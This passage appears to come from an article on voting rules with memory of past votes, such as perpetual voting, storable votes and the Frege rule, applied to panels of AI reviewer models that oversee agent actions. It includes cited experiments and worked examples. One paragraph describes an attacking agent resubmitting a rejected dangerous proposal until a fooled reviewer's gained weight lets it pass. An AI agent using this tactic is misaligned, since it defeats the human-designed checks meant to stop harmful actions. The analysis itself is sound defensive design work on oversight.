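Rules with memory can go badly wrong when a reviewer misses a vote. Suppose nine reviewers use Perpetual Consensus and one model is offline for four decisions, on which the other eight agree. If the system records the absent model as approving nothing, its weight rises by 1 per decision, from 1 to 5. The others each gain 1 and lose 9/8 per decision, so each one's weight falls to 1/2. When the absent model returns, it can outvote the other eight combined, 5 to 4 (own calculation).

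In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) studied this problem by simulating 50 decisions by 20 voters, split into groups of 14 and 6. Absences generally led to longer dry spells and less equal influence, especially under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota. The researchers then gave each absent voter an artificial delegate, a statistical model that used the voter's past choices to predict which options they would approve. The delegates largely restored the results of full attendance unless voters missed more than half of the decisions, which left too little data to learn from.

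The simulated voters had stable preferences and judged options by a few known features, which makes votes easier to predict. A reviewer is most useful when it notices something unusual, and a delegate trained on its past votes could easily miss that. An operator can avoid the worst effect more simply by freezing an absent reviewer's weight.

### Saving votes for what matters most

Perpetual voting treats all losses as equal, though a member may care much more about some decisions than others. Under storable votes, a method the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, each member has a stock of votes and chooses how many to cast on each decision.

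Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2008), in *Minorities and Storable Votes*, give an example in which group A, with 55 people, and group B, with 45, disagree with each other about three proposals. Winning the first, second and third proposals is worth 3, 2 and 1 points to each member of A, and 1, 2 and 3 to each member of B. Under majority rule, A wins every time and the total payoff is 55 × 6 = 330. If B wins the third proposal, A's members get 5 points each and B's get 3, which raises the total to 275 + 135 = 410 (own calculation). Trading votes would not produce this result, because A already wins everything and has nothing to gain by trading. But if B's members can save their votes for the third proposal, they may win it.

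To test the idea, Casella and colleagues ran 11 laboratory sessions with students at three American universities. Most sessions used committees of five, in which three members always opposed the proposals and two always supported them. Each committee voted on two proposals in a row. Each member had one regular vote on each proposal and two bonus votes to use on either or split between them. Members saw how much the first proposal was worth to them, from 1 to 100 points, before voting on it, but learned the value of the second only afterward.

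If values are independent, each member's best strategy is to spend both bonus votes on the first proposal if it is worth more than 50 points to them, and otherwise to save both. The minority then wins the first proposal when more minority members than majority members spend their bonus votes. This happens in 6 of the 32 equally likely cases, or about 19% (own calculation). When all members of a group have the same values, the predicted figure is 25%.

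The results were close to these predictions:

| Measure | Independent values | Shared values within each group |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals the minority won | About 15% | 22% to 26% |
| Minority member's payoff, relative to a majority member's | 16% to 20% | 32% to 44% |
| Change in total payoff compared with majority rule | −10 points | +2 points |

The first two rows cover committees of five, and under majority rule both figures would be zero. The last row, which also includes a session with committees of nine, gives total payoff as a percentage of the greatest possible gain over random decisions. Storable votes helped the minority considerably, but they raised the total only when members of a group cared about the same proposals, and then only slightly. The theory had predicted a gain of 7 points in that case. Participants did not play perfectly, but most cast more votes when more was at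 stake, which was enough to produce most of the predicted benefit for the minority.

### Sharing wins and judging facts

All these schemes assume that a member who loses a vote is worse off. Casella and colleagues write that their model combines "divergent preferences, not diffuse information". If two friends want Indian food, an Indian dinner is good for them whatever the others think. But if two reviewers believe a command is safe and seven believe it will delete customer data, the two reviewers' recent losses do not make the command safer.

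A voting rule that takes past losses into account can make a panel worse in the cases where it most needs a majority. The table compares three rules for panels of three (own calculation). Under Perpetual Reset, the side with more members wins ties.

| Rule | Accuracy if each reviewer is independently right 80% of the time | Accuracy if two are always right and one is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 89.6% | 100% |
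| Perpetual Reset | 89.0% | 66.7% |
| Lottery voting | 80.0% | 66.7% |

Counting past losses does almost no harm when the reviewers are equally good, because no reviewer loses often enough to gain much weight. But a reviewer that is always wrong always loses under simple majority, and Perpetual Reset compensates by letting it decide every third case. Voters can gain weight by pretending to object, but a reviewer with poor judgment also gains it through sincere objections.

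A defender of rules with memory could reply that the outvoted reviewer may be right. Suppose A and B approve everything, and C rejects only the proposals it considers dangerous. Under Perpetual Consensus, C loses the first disagreement, wins the second and loses the third, after which all the weights return to 1 and the pattern repeats (own calculation). C therefore blocks a third of the proposals it objects to. The panel should block far more of them if C's objections are usually right, for example by giving C a veto, and none if they are usually wrong. The record of wins and losses does not show which is the case.

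Perpetual PAV helps reviewers that object often, but it would not help C, which rarely objects, even if C's objections were always right. On a panel of three, a lone reviewer outweighs the other two only after winning less than about half as often as they have. A reviewer that objects to most proposals can reach that point, but one that objects to 1% of them never comes close (own calculation).

An attacking agent can also exploit this memory by resubmitting a rejected proposal. Suppose a new panel of three uses Perpetual Consensus, and a dangerous proposal fools one reviewer while the other two refuse it. The fooled reviewer's weight rises to 2, and the others' weights fall to 1/2 each. If the agent submits the same proposal again and nobody changes their vote, the panel approves it by a weight of 2 to 1. Lottery voting would give the agent only a 5/9 chance of approval within two attempts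 (own calculation).

Storable votes let a reviewer save its votes for the cases where it is most confident, but a fixed stock limits how often it can act on that confidence. Suppose three reviewers, A, B and C, vote on two proposals with the same regular and bonus votes as in the experiment, and C recognizes that both proposals are dangerous while A and B do not. C can stop the first by casting three votes against two, but then has only one vote left and cannot stop the second (own calculation). The limit exists to keep people from claiming that every issue is vital to them. Reviewers with no stake in the outcome have less reason to exaggerate, and an operator can correct an overconfident one by checking its past confidence against the results.

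The researchers caution against using their schemes everywhere. Lackner notes that fairness to every voter may not be the right goal in high-stakes political decisions, especially if some voters hold extreme and harmful views. Harrenstein and colleagues warn that extremists would eventually win under Frege's law, and consider it best suited to "low-stake, high-frequency settings". A review panel votes often, but some of its decisions have very high stakes.

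### Where a record of past votes can help

A rule that remembers past losses is safer for assigning reviews than for deciding verdicts. Suppose an operator sends each proposal to one of two models and wants the stronger one to handle 60%. The modified Frege rule would give that model exactly three of every five proposals. Random draws would give it exactly three in only 35% of groups of five (own calculation).

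A running score can also reflect the stakes, which a fixed timetable cannot. On the earlier panel of four, for example, the operator could always give the chair to the reviewer whose chaired payments add up to the least so far. If one reviewer chaired a $17,000 payment first, the other three would share the chair for the next 51 payments of $1,000 each (own calculation). As with a rotation schedule, the operator should keep the scores secret.

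Audits are another good use, because they can show whether an outvoted reviewer was right. Each reviewer could have a fixed number of requests per month for a thorough check of proposals that the panel approved over its objection, and save them for the most worrying cases. This is a form of storable voting in which a reviewer uses its votes to get evidence instead of to influence a verdict. If a reviewer's objections turn out to be wrong in all of ten audits, its objections of that kind are probably right less than 26% of the time (own calculation, 95% confidence). If most of the audits support the reviewer, the operator has a reason to give it more weight, which lost votes alone would not provide.

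Some reviews involve value judgments, such as which of several harmless replies is most respectful, or whose project should get spare computing time first. Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023), in *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, tested rules with memory on such questions. They used data from the Moral Machine, an online survey about ethical dilemmas, to train a separate model of people's preferences in each country, then had the models vote on new dilemmas. Unless the countries largely agreed, voting rules that guaranteed groups a proportional share of the decisions satisfied the countries much more equally than a single model trained on answers from all of them.

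Chandak and colleagues suggest the same approach for an agent that is unsure which moral theory is correct. The agent would give each theory votes in proportion to how plausible it finds the theory, and would follow that theory's recommendation on a corresponding share of decisions. Borodin and Lueger also mention a possible application to groups of language models that make a series of joint decisions.

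Many proposals raise both kinds of question. For example, a panel reviewing a public message may have to check whether it reveals private data and also choose its tone. The operator can first have the panel vote on whether each version is safe, ignoring past losses, and then use a rule that counts past losses to choose among the safe versions. A reviewer that has often lost on tone can then get the tone it prefers, but its past losses never help an unsafe message pass.
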